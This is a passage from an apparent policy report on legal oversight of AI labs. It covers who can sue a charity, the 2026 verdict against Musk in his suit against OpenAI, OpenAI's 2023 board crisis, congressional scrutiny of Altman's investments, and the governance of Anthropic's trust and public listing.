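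A listing by itself probably does not trigger the 21 days' notice that OpenAI owes the attorneys general, because the sale of ordinary shares does not transfer control. Any state that wants to set conditions would have to act on its own initiative. In its May letter, the Eyes on OpenAI coalition asked Bonta to order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the listing and to check whether the Foundation's governance protects it from conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project. If a valuation before the listing showed that the Foundation had received too little, OpenAI could correct the split among a limited group of existing investors. After the listing, any extra shares for the Foundation would also dilute pension funds and small savers who had paid the market price.

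## Going to court: who can sue and what a judge can order

If neither state acts before OpenAI lists its shares, few others can take the matter to court. Anyone who sues needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, and courts rarely grant it when the complaint is that a charity has abandoned its purpose. Elon Musk got further than any other private critic of OpenAI. He was allowed to sue, but lost after a three-week trial because he had waited too long to do so.

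### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

The attorney general always has standing, and in California nobody else did until 1964. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's Supreme Court let some of the college's trustees sue to stop it from becoming a conventional medical school, partly because it saw practical problems in relying on one official to supervise every charity. California's Corporations Code now gives standing to a charity's officers and directors, to people with a contractual or property interest in its assets, and to anyone the attorney general authorises.

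Directors usually know the most, but they must hold a seat to file suit. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a director who has already sued can continue after losing the seat. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on the OpenAI board that fired Altman in 2023, lost their seats when he returned a few days later. They would probably have had to sue within those few days.

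A private person who sues with the attorney general's permission is called a relator. The relator normally pays for the case, but the attorney general controls it and can end it. Similarly, Delaware's attorney general can, at a private party's request, ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter. Such suits cost the state little, but they depend on the same official whose inaction made the private party want to sue.

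Anyone else has to show a special interest in the charity, meaning a stake that the general public does not share. Courts usually look for a small, identifiable group. In 1990, for example, a court in Washington, D.C., let elderly women who were eligible for a charitable home challenge its trustees' plan to close it. This doctrine is little help to critics of OpenAI, because OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, which gives no one a special interest.

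These limits exist mainly because lawsuits use up a charity's money and its directors' time, even when the charity wins. The judges in *Holt* wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the public, and worried less about suits by trustees, who are few in number.

It is less clear whether donors can sue. For decades, American courts followed the Second Restatement, a 1959 summary of trust law under which the settlor, the person whose gift creates a trust, had no standing to sue. The Third Restatement, in a volume published in 2012, explicitly gives the settlor standing. OpenAI and Musk spent much of 2025 arguing over which version applied in California.

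### Musk's gifts and claims

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, though earlier accounts put the total at about $45 million. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. Almost $10 million of that came after he left the board in February 2018. He gave first through YC.org, a charity that collected money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity.

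Musk sued in federal court in California in August 2024, and his complaint eventually contained 26 claims. The most important was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source, and that Altman and Brockman had broken both conditions by moving the work into a company. The second main claim was unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

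The best evidence for Musk came from the founders' messages and notes. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Two months later, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

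OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's gifts came without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. They said nobody had promised that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had known about the plans for a company and wanted to control it. The record partly supports them, since Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. They also argued that OpenAI had spent his donations years before he sued.

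### The rulings before trial

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reported that she called it a "toss-up" whether the gifts had created a trust. She found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves to show that Musk was likely to win. Fortune (2025) concluded that the case would depend on whether there was a trust.

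That October, OpenAI (2025) asked her to decide the case without a trial, arguing mainly that Musk lacked standing and had created no trust. She refused in January 2026. She found that Musk had standing both as a settlor and through his special interest in the gifts. She relied on the Third Restatement and on a 2005 case in which a California court let a donor sue over a professorship that the University of California, Los Angeles had failed to fill properly.

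OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up his interest in the money when he put it into donor-advised funds and became entitled to a tax deduction. In the precedent it cited, a donor had sued his own fund over its fees and lost. Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's case was different, because he was suing the charity that received the money and had used his right to advise the funds to send it there. She warned that the opposite ruling would weaken the enforcement of many charitable trusts. Her reasoning could help other donors to AI labs, many of whom probably give through such funds.

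Her ruling on conditions is easier to criticise. A gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, creates a trust even when the recipient is a research hospital, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. By analogy, she accepted that a donor could give on the condition that a nonprofit stay a nonprofit, and left for trial whether Musk had done so. But almost everyone who gives to a nonprofit expects it to remain one. If a few emails are enough to make that expectation a condition, general gifts become hard to distinguish from specific ones.

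OpenAI argued that California's standing statute did not apply to a charity incorporated in Delaware. In a footnote to the order, Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and operated there. The footnote may matter more to regulators than to donors, because OpenAI's lawyers had raised a similar doubt about the attorney general's authority in 2025. Her ruling weakens that argument, although it does not bind other courts.

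Of the 26 claims in Musk's case, four remained against OpenAI in early April, OpenAI (2026) told the court. Musk dropped the two fraud claims a few days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported that the judge split the trial into liability and remedies phases and limited the jury to an advisory role.

In early April, Musk changed the remedies he was seeking, which OpenAI called a "legal ambush", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that by the time of the trial he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the OpenAI Foundation and the court to dismantle the for-profit company. WYSU (2026) adds that he wanted Altman removed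 from the Foundation's board, and both Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs at the company.

### The verdict and the time limits

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours before finding unanimously that both claims against OpenAI had been filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case from the bench, including the claim against Microsoft, and adopted the verdict in writing two days later.

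The time limit in such a case runs from the date when the claimant discovered the wrong, or should have. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counting back from his lawsuit gives a cut-off date for each claim, and the claim came too late if he discovered the wrong, or should have, before then. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports a later cut-off for the claim against Microsoft, because he did not sue Microsoft until November 2024.

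| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk stops his quarterly gifts. He later testified that he had begun to suspect he was being "swindled" |
| August 31, 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit OpenAI LP |
| March 11, 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, and Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
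| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI |
| August 5, 2021 | Cut-off for breach of charitable trust, and for the fraud claims he dropped |
| November 2021 | Cut-off for the claim against Microsoft |
| August 5, 2022 | Cut-off for unjust enrichment |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion, the deal that Musk said revealed the breach |
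| August 5, 2024 | Musk sues |

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. Altman told him in 2019 that the new company's investors "should never expect a profit". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the cap on profits was or that the nonprofit had transferred almost all its research. This was enough to get Musk a trial, but his public remark in September 2020 that OpenAI was in Microsoft's hands was hard to explain away, because anyone who believed that had good reason to start asking questions.

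### What the court left undecided

The verdict form told jurors to stop once they found the claims late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, so they never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. They also did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, or whether Microsoft had helped. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) notes that they also did not reach OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which was that Musk did not deserve a remedy because he had wrongly tried to hire away its staff. The judge kept most evidence on AI safety out of the trial.

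Both sides exaggerated what the decision meant. Musk called it a "calendar technicality", but the jury did make a finding about what he knew and when. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive", saying the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use against a competitor, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury made no finding about why Musk waited.

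The verdict does not settle the matter for California, which was not a party to the case. State law gives the attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust. If that period began with the transfer of research and staff in 2019, it runs until 2029. Bonta agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, so he would first need grounds to reopen it.

Musk's appeal had not formally begun by mid-August 2026. Because other claims in the lawsuit are still pending, he cannot normally appeal until the whole case ends. On May 19 he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would let him appeal early. Mondaq reported that the judge had not granted the request and that he had filed no notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his statement that he would appeal. xAI's appeal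 is in a separate case about trade secrets.

Musk would face a difficult appeal. When he should have known is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn factual findings that have good evidence behind them. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The remaining claims are mostly about competition law. Gonzalez Rogers has openly doubted them, and Swift (2026) quotes her as saying there is "a lot of competition in this particular industry". She appointed a senior federal judge from Alabama as mediator on July 1, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). A settlement in mediation could end the whole dispute before an appeal court considers the charity claims.

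### A rival as enforcer

Musk could afford years of litigation and had been present when the founders made their promises. His lawyers could demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so the public learned that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the company, and that the cap on investors' profits was "north of $250 billion". That figure broadly supports the outside estimate of $272 billion that critics had used to calculate what the nonprofit gave up. The trial also produced the testimony on the safety committee's two delays. Neither attorney general's review put as much on the public record.

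Musk's motives were mixed at best, since he had launched xAI about a year and a half before he sued. Gonzalez Rogers, speaking without the jury present, called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was attacking OpenAI's for-profit structure while building a for-profit AI company. Reuters' *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows* (2026) reports that Musk messaged Brockman two days before the trial to ask about a settlement. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk allegedly answered that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America".

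A claim can be valid even if the person suing has a bad motive, and a charity benefits from getting its property back whoever sues. But a rival may seek remedies the charity does not need. Dismantling OpenAI's company would have helped xAI at least as much as the Foundation, whose wealth is almost entirely in that company. A rival can also settle for a private advantage and abandon the public's claim. California reduces this risk by requiring that the attorney general be notified of a donor's suit and letting the office join it.

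On April 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Elon Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon said that Musk had repeatedly tried to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain. Particle News, an aggregator, reported that the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was reviewing the letter and that OpenAI thought damages of more than $100 billion would cripple the Foundation. Musk changed the remedies he wanted that same week, which made the objection about damages much weaker.

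The lab's request had some basis, because a regulator should know if a competitor is using charity law to gain control of a charity. But the lab was also asking its own supervisors to investigate its accuser. An ordinary donor with a good claim but less money than Musk might well have given up at that point.

### What a judge can order

| Remedy | What the judge does | Difficulty with a lab like OpenAI |
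|---|---|---|
| Removing directors | Dismisses them for dishonesty or a serious breach of duty, and may bar them from returning for a time | The remaining directors normally choose the replacements |
| Returning assets | Makes whoever holds the charity's property, or profits from it, give it back to the charity | Investors' money paid for much of the value |
| Redirecting a gift | Sends the money to another charity with a similar purpose | Few charities do similar work |
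| Dissolution | Closes the charity and distributes what it owns | Someone else must take over its power to appoint the company's directors |

Musk's case shows how hard the second remedy would be to calculate. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations, about 3,500 times what Musk gave. The verdict came an hour into Wazzan's testimony, so the judge never ruled on his method. That method would have needed to separate the effect of the early gifts from that of the staff's work and more than $13 billion from Microsoft. The Foundation also owns about a quarter of the company, so it would in effect have borne about a quarter of any payment by the company.

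New York used several of these remedies against the Donald J. Trump Foundation. The state's attorney general sued it in June 2018, partly because Trump's presidential campaign had directed how the charity spent money it raised for military veterans in 2016. The foundation agreed that December to close under court supervision. In November 2019 a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million, which went to eight charities along with the foundation's remaining $1.8 million or so. The state had also asked for a ten-year ban on Trump running charities in New York, but settled for restrictions on his future charity work.

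The case took 17 months from lawsuit to judgment, even though the foundation had no employees and nobody needed it to continue. Closing the OpenAI Foundation would be far riskier, because it appoints the directors of a company that more than a billion people may depend on in some way. A judge would probably prefer to replace directors or transfer the special voting shares to a new charity.

### The Charity Commission in England and Wales

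American attorneys general can investigate a charity and threaten legal action, and California's can order a charity to stop unlawful conduct, but they need a judge to remove a director. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission, a government regulator, can act without going to court first. Once it opens a formal inquiry, it can demand documents, freeze bank accounts, block transactions, suspend trustees (the British term for a charity's directors) and appoint a manager to run the charity. If it finds serious misconduct or mismanagement, it can remove trustees, ban people from running charities for up to 15 years, and order a charity to close. Those affected can appeal to a tribunal.

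The Commission used some of these powers in the case of the Captain Tom Foundation, named after a British army veteran who raised millions for health charities during the pandemic. In 2024 it banned his daughter from running charities for ten years and her husband for eight, after finding that the family had repeatedly benefited from its links to the charity. The couple declined to donate a book advance of almost £1.5 million, and the Commission could not make them hand it over because taking money from private hands generally requires a court order.

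A regulator with these powers could have frozen OpenAI's restructuring in 2024 while it valued the assets, and could have replaced conflicted directors before they voted on the deal. The attorneys general had to negotiate for much less. But a mistaken suspension does its damage before any tribunal hears the appeal. The Commission also has only a few hundred staff to oversee about 170,000 charities. It has little direct power over a company that a charity owns, and in OpenAI's case most of the decisions that worry critics are made in the company.

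### Whether more people should be able to sue

The argument for wider standing is that state charity offices have too few officials, so many breaches probably go unnoticed or unpunished. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, already lets the person who creates a charitable trust (the settlor) sue to enforce it. Gonzalez Rogers's order applies much the same idea to a gift to a nonprofit corporation. Advocates could go further and seek standing for all donors, or for the people a charity is meant to help.

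Letting beneficiaries sue works for a charity that serves a small group, such as a home for elderly women. OpenAI's intended beneficiaries are everyone, so the same rule would let anyone sue, including competitors and customers with grievances. Extending standing to donors keeps the number of possible plaintiffs manageable, but it gives the right to enforce a public purpose mainly to rich people, some of whom fund or own rival labs. At the Allen Institute for AI, the donor with the strongest claim to standing might be the funder whose influence needs checking.

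Musk's case gives the harassment objection some support. He filed 26 claims and took two to a verdict. The jury took two hours to decide against him on the time-limit defence. That defence could not end the case earlier because the facts were in dispute, so the two sides litigated for 21 months before the jury heard them. OpenAI could afford that, but a nonprofit lab with a budget of a few million dollars could not. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits.

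As a compromise, English law lets anyone with an interest in a charity sue over how its trustees run it, but only with the consent of the Charity Commission or, if the Commission refuses, a High Court judge. An American statute could give the attorney general a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to take over the case, allow it or refuse it. After a refusal, the person bringing the case could ask a judge for permission, which a relator action doesn't allow. The statute could also require that any money recovered go to the charity and that a judge approve any settlement.

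This would screen out most nuisance suits before the expensive exchange of documents begins. It would probably not have stopped Musk, whose claim survived two attempts to dismiss it, but the attorney general would have had to take a public position on his claim within weeks. It would also do nothing about late claims. A donor has three years to sue from the first good reason for suspicion, and may spend most of that time being reassured. Giving donors ten years, as the attorney general has, would let a donor who is also a rival wait longer for the most damaging moment to sue. A safer change would be to make a charity notify its large donors whenever it transfers most of its assets, so that both know when the three years begin.

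## Examining founders' control and private interests

A case like Musk's concerns promises people made years earlier. To catch problems sooner, an overseer has to examine the people who run a lab today, starting with who can appoint and remove its directors. The overseer also needs to know which of the founder's other holdings do business with the lab, who reviews those dealings, and which outsiders can see this information.

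Altman's outside holdings matter more than most founders' do. McDonnell and Rozenshtein recall that he had repeatedly given assurances, including to the Senate, that he owned no part of OpenAI. A chief executive who owns part of a supplier and none of the company can only gain when the company overpays that supplier, whereas one with a large shareholding in the company would lose money.

### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

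On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. In public they said little more than that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

Altman's private interests were apparently part of the reason OpenAI's board fired him in 2023. According to press reports that the House Oversight Committee (2026) later quoted, the directors worried that they knew little about his investments and could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed him, said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. OpenAI said he had no financial interest in the fund, and he gave up ownership that year.

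The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire both. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion for OpenAI. Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive, also supported Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him then left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting seat, which it later gave up.

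The directors could dismiss Altman, but they did not control the things that made OpenAI valuable. Researchers could resign, and Microsoft already had a licence to the technology and supplied the computers that ran it. Staff and investors are more likely to accept a dismissal if the directors publish their evidence, have a successor who wants the job, and can promise that staff shares will keep their value. OpenAI's board did none of this, so a better prepared board with proof of serious misconduct might achieve more than this episode suggests.

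The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI's new board and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders still know little about the evidence.

### The House inquiry into Altman's investments

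On May 8, 2026, during Musk's trial, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest. Comer said the committee was investigating whether executives used money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies in which they had a stake. He based his allegations on press reports and disclosures at the trial.

The main allegation concerned Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million in 2021. Altman reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. Some employees reportedly avoided an internal chat channel about the deal for fear their comments would end up in court. Comer also cited Brockman's stakes in two start-ups that Altman had backed and in Altman's family fund. Hoodline's *Comer Demands Answers From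 Sam Altman Over OpenAI Deals* (2026) adds that Brockman testified that his OpenAI stake was worth nearly $30 billion.

If the reported price is right, a $500 million investment would have raised the paper value of each 1% of Helion by at least $290 million. That does not prove wrongdoing. A lab that needs enormous amounts of electricity has a plausible reason to invest in fusion, and Comer did not allege that OpenAI had completed the deal. Delaware law also generally protects a deal in which an executive has a personal stake if directors without one know the facts and approve it in good faith. It therefore matters a great deal who at OpenAI reviewed the proposal and what Altman told them.

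After Altman's return, the new board reportedly set up an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, without disclosing the details. Comer asked for a briefing from the executive who oversees that work, all documents about the committee since 2015, and every past and present conflict-of-interest policy, by May 22. A charity's Form 990 is no substitute for these records, because the charity reports whether it has a conflict policy and whether officers must disclose their interests every year, but does not have to attach the policy or the disclosures.

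OpenAI did not immediately answer press questions about the letter, according to Hoodline, and neither side appears to have published a reply or any findings since. Comer did not issue a subpoena, so the letter had no legal force. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) mentions that the Democrats swept the November midterm elections, so Comer should lose the chair in January 2027. His successor could drop the inquiry or issue a subpoena.

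Six Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, to investigate similar claims. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reports that they were worried about state pension funds and small investors, who would automatically own OpenAI shares through index funds after a listing. That concern is reasonable, but it is about investors' money. Charity oversight is concerned with whether the Foundation's directors let a company under their control enrich an insider, and California's attorney general can demand the documents that would show whether they did. The IRS might also have a role, because the tax on excess benefits covers what an insider receives through a company the charity controls.

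### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI after growing disillusioned with Altman's leadership, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). They set up Anthropic as a for-profit company and later gave people with no financial stake in it partial control of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that pays nothing and serves only to elect and remove directors.

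Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique. Trustees serve one-year terms, and current trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company puts it. This gives the company some influence over the people meant to check it. No regulator, court or member of the public has a say in the choice.

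The trust's power was meant to grow in stages. According to the timetable in that critique's discussion, it would be able to elect three of the company's five directors from November 2024. Trust-appointed directors became a majority only in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, according to Anthropic. They soon lost that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), reported that another trust-appointed director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and that the trust, which could have filled his seat, had still not done so in early October. This left the board with three trust directors and three others for about five months. During that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the trust was meant to oversee, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

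Anthropic rewrote the terms for its stock market listing in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the disclosure document that a company files before selling shares to the public, confirms that the trust generally elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes an important exception for one of the seven seats:

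| Who fills the seats | Early October 2026 | Under the listing terms |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4, with one vacant | 3 |
| The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | 0 | 1 |
| Holders of common stock | 2 | 3 |
| Holders of preferred stock | 1 | 0 |

The nominating committee limits the trust's power because the seventh director can join or leave the board only if the committee agrees. The founders will probably control this committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who is a founder, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee.

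The founders also control the vote for the three ordinary seats. Their company, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the share follows the other shareholders' votes if the founders cannot agree, and that the first draft of the filing had no founder share. The arrangement has no end date, but it lapses once most of the founders have gone.

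Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the Class A shareholders' part of the vote at 49.9%. The founders also own Class A shares and hold about 10% of the company, so they probably control around 55% of the votes. That would not change much unless they sold a great deal of stock, because the special share keeps its 50.1% however little else they own.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to act through its directors, and because it has sole control of only three seats, it would need one more vote. The OpenAI Foundation has more legal power, since it alone appoints every director of its company. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, because none of them sits on the company's board, while nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on the board of OpenAI's company. An effective check would need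 both legal power and independence.

### Who can change the trust's terms

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained how the trust's terms could change. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend the terms without the trustees' agreement. The lawyers called this a "failsafe" for investors and said the required supermajority would grow over time. Critics thought it could make the trust powerless, since Anthropic had not published the thresholds. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard Law paper that rated Anthropic's governance model above OpenAI's but drew attention to the investors' power to end the trust.

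With the listing, Anthropic employees other than the founders now receive Class E stock, which has no financial value and carries votes only on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

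The same kind of coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but OpenAI's staff and chief executive had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's could use a formal vote. There is a reasonable case for giving them that power. Trustees can make mistakes, nobody outside the trust elects them, and employees who understand the models may notice a bad decision sooner than five part-time outsiders. But the listing made thousands of employees rich on paper, and an overseer should expect them to be least willing to support the trust when its caution would cost them the most.

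OpenAI would find it harder than Anthropic to loosen its commitments, because it needs the written consent of California's attorney general to end the memorandum. Nobody outside Anthropic has a similar veto over its trust. A scholar quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked both states to modify their terms because its structure was lowering the price of a listing. The states could refuse or demand something in return.

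### Whether an attorney general has a role at Anthropic

An attorney general who tried to supervise the trust as a charity would probably fail, even though its purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, sounds charitable. Charity law protects property that people have given for a public purpose, and the trust's only known holding is a share with no economic rights. The trust also has to help the company balance its public benefit against stockholders' profits, and a purpose that includes private profit is generally not charitable.

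Delaware allows trusts for non-charitable purposes and lets the founding document name who may enforce them. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust, and so could stockholders who had owned enough shares for long enough. If the trustees neglected their duty, the main parties with standing would be the company they were supposed to watch and its investors. Adding an attorney general would be useful, and Anthropic could do so in the trust agreement without otherwise changing its status.

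Attorneys general still have their usual powers over Anthropic, such as enforcing consumer protection law and, in Delaware, asking a court to revoke its charter. According to Head Topics, Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that fund is a charity, an attorney general could protect its shares, but the shares would give the fund little power over the company.

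### Suing a public benefit corporation

Only stockholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

When private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, a claimant needed a 2% stake, worth about $19 billion, to meet the threshold. Once the company was listed, about 20,600 shares were enough, worth about $2 million at the first day's closing price of about $97, so a single well-paid employee could now qualify. OpenAI is still private and worth about $852 billion, so a claimant there needs roughly $17 billion in shares. The only realistic candidates are the Foundation, Microsoft and a handful of others.

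Winning such a lawsuit is much harder than qualifying to bring one. Directors meet their duty if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. A board that discussed a dangerous release and went ahead for commercial reasons would probably have met its duty. A claimant would have a better chance if they could show that the directors never considered the risk or that one of them stood to profit personally. Even then, most Delaware companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the most likely result is an order to stop or reconsider.

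Stockholders can look for evidence before they sue. Delaware lets any stockholder, even one with a single share, inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating a credible suspicion of wrongdoing. Since 2025 the law has listed these records, which include board minutes, papers that went to the board, and the questionnaires in which directors and officers disclose their interests. The company can require stockholders to keep the records confidential. An investor who suspected a deal like the one Altman reportedly proposed could still find out what he had declared and whether he left the room when the board discussed it.

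### xAI and the Chan Zuckerberg LLC

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. It had given up that status by May 2024, though this became widely known only in August 2025. Three months after that May, Musk sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. A benefit corporation can give up its status with its shareholders' approval and doesn't need a regulator's permission. In Delaware, a board resolution and a majority of the votes are normally enough. Anthropic's founders could supply the votes, so the directors elected by the trust would have to block the resolution to prevent the change.

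xAI then made deals with Musk's other companies that were much larger than the Helion deal. In 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social network, and in 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company he runs, bought xAI. He controlled both sides each time, and the prices determined how much of the combined company the other investors received. If a charity had owned xAI, an attorney general could have demanded an independent valuation. xAI's former benefit status would have added only a shareholder's right to complain.

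Zuckerberg and Chan's LLC has no outside shareholders and no legally required purpose, so nobody could sue over its mission. Zuckerberg has a clear conflict of interest because he runs Meta, which develops its own AI models, while the couple's money also pays for Biohub, a nonprofit that builds AI models for biology. An overseer can trace some of the money, since Zuckerberg has to report the LLC's sales of Meta shares to the SEC, and Biohub files public tax returns and is supervised by California as a charity. The LLC does not have to disclose private investments it makes between selling shares and funding Biohub.

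### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering so far. Its founders now have to disclose more about their interests. A listed American company must report any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, senior executive or large shareholder has a material interest, and must explain how it reviews such deals. If OpenAI had been listed, a public filing would have had to disclose an investment in Helion and Altman's interest in it, and investors would not have had to rely on leaks or wait for a trial.

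Investors can also sue more easily over false statements. If a prospectus misstates something important, people who bought shares in the offering can sue for their losses, however few shares they hold, without having to show that the company meant to deceive them. This covers what Anthropic wrote about its trust and its safety practices as well as its revenue. The risk of being sued also gives the company's lawyers a reason to word its promises cautiously. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

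The listing gives the public no real power over the board. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned buyers the structure would make it harder to remove directors or force a merger. Courts are unlikely to help buyers who accepted those terms. The Legal 500 contrasts Anthropic with the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders face a lawsuit in Delaware because they tried to add such control seven years after its listing. Founders who want to avoid a challenge therefore have a strong reason to secure control before the first public sale, when only insiders and private investors can object.

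Index funds may weaken shareholder pressure further. The research firm Intropic expects them to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026, and they seldom sue the companies they hold. Other shareholders will mostly want a higher share price, so they could sue over caution as easily as over recklessness. Anthropic prepared for such lawsuits by warning in its prospectus that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". That warning gives it a defence if it delays a model and the shares fall, and the defence would be much the same if the delay had nothing to do with safety.

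## Applying AI safety law to nonprofit and donor-funded labs

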